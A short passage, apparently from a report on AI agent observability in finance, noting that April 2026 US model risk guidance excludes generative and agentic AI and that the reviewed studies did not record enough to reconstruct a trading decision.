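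Firms could keep this information themselves, but current US guidance does not specify what they should record. The model risk guidance that US regulators issued in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI, according to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance*. None of the studies the survey reviewed recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single trading decision.
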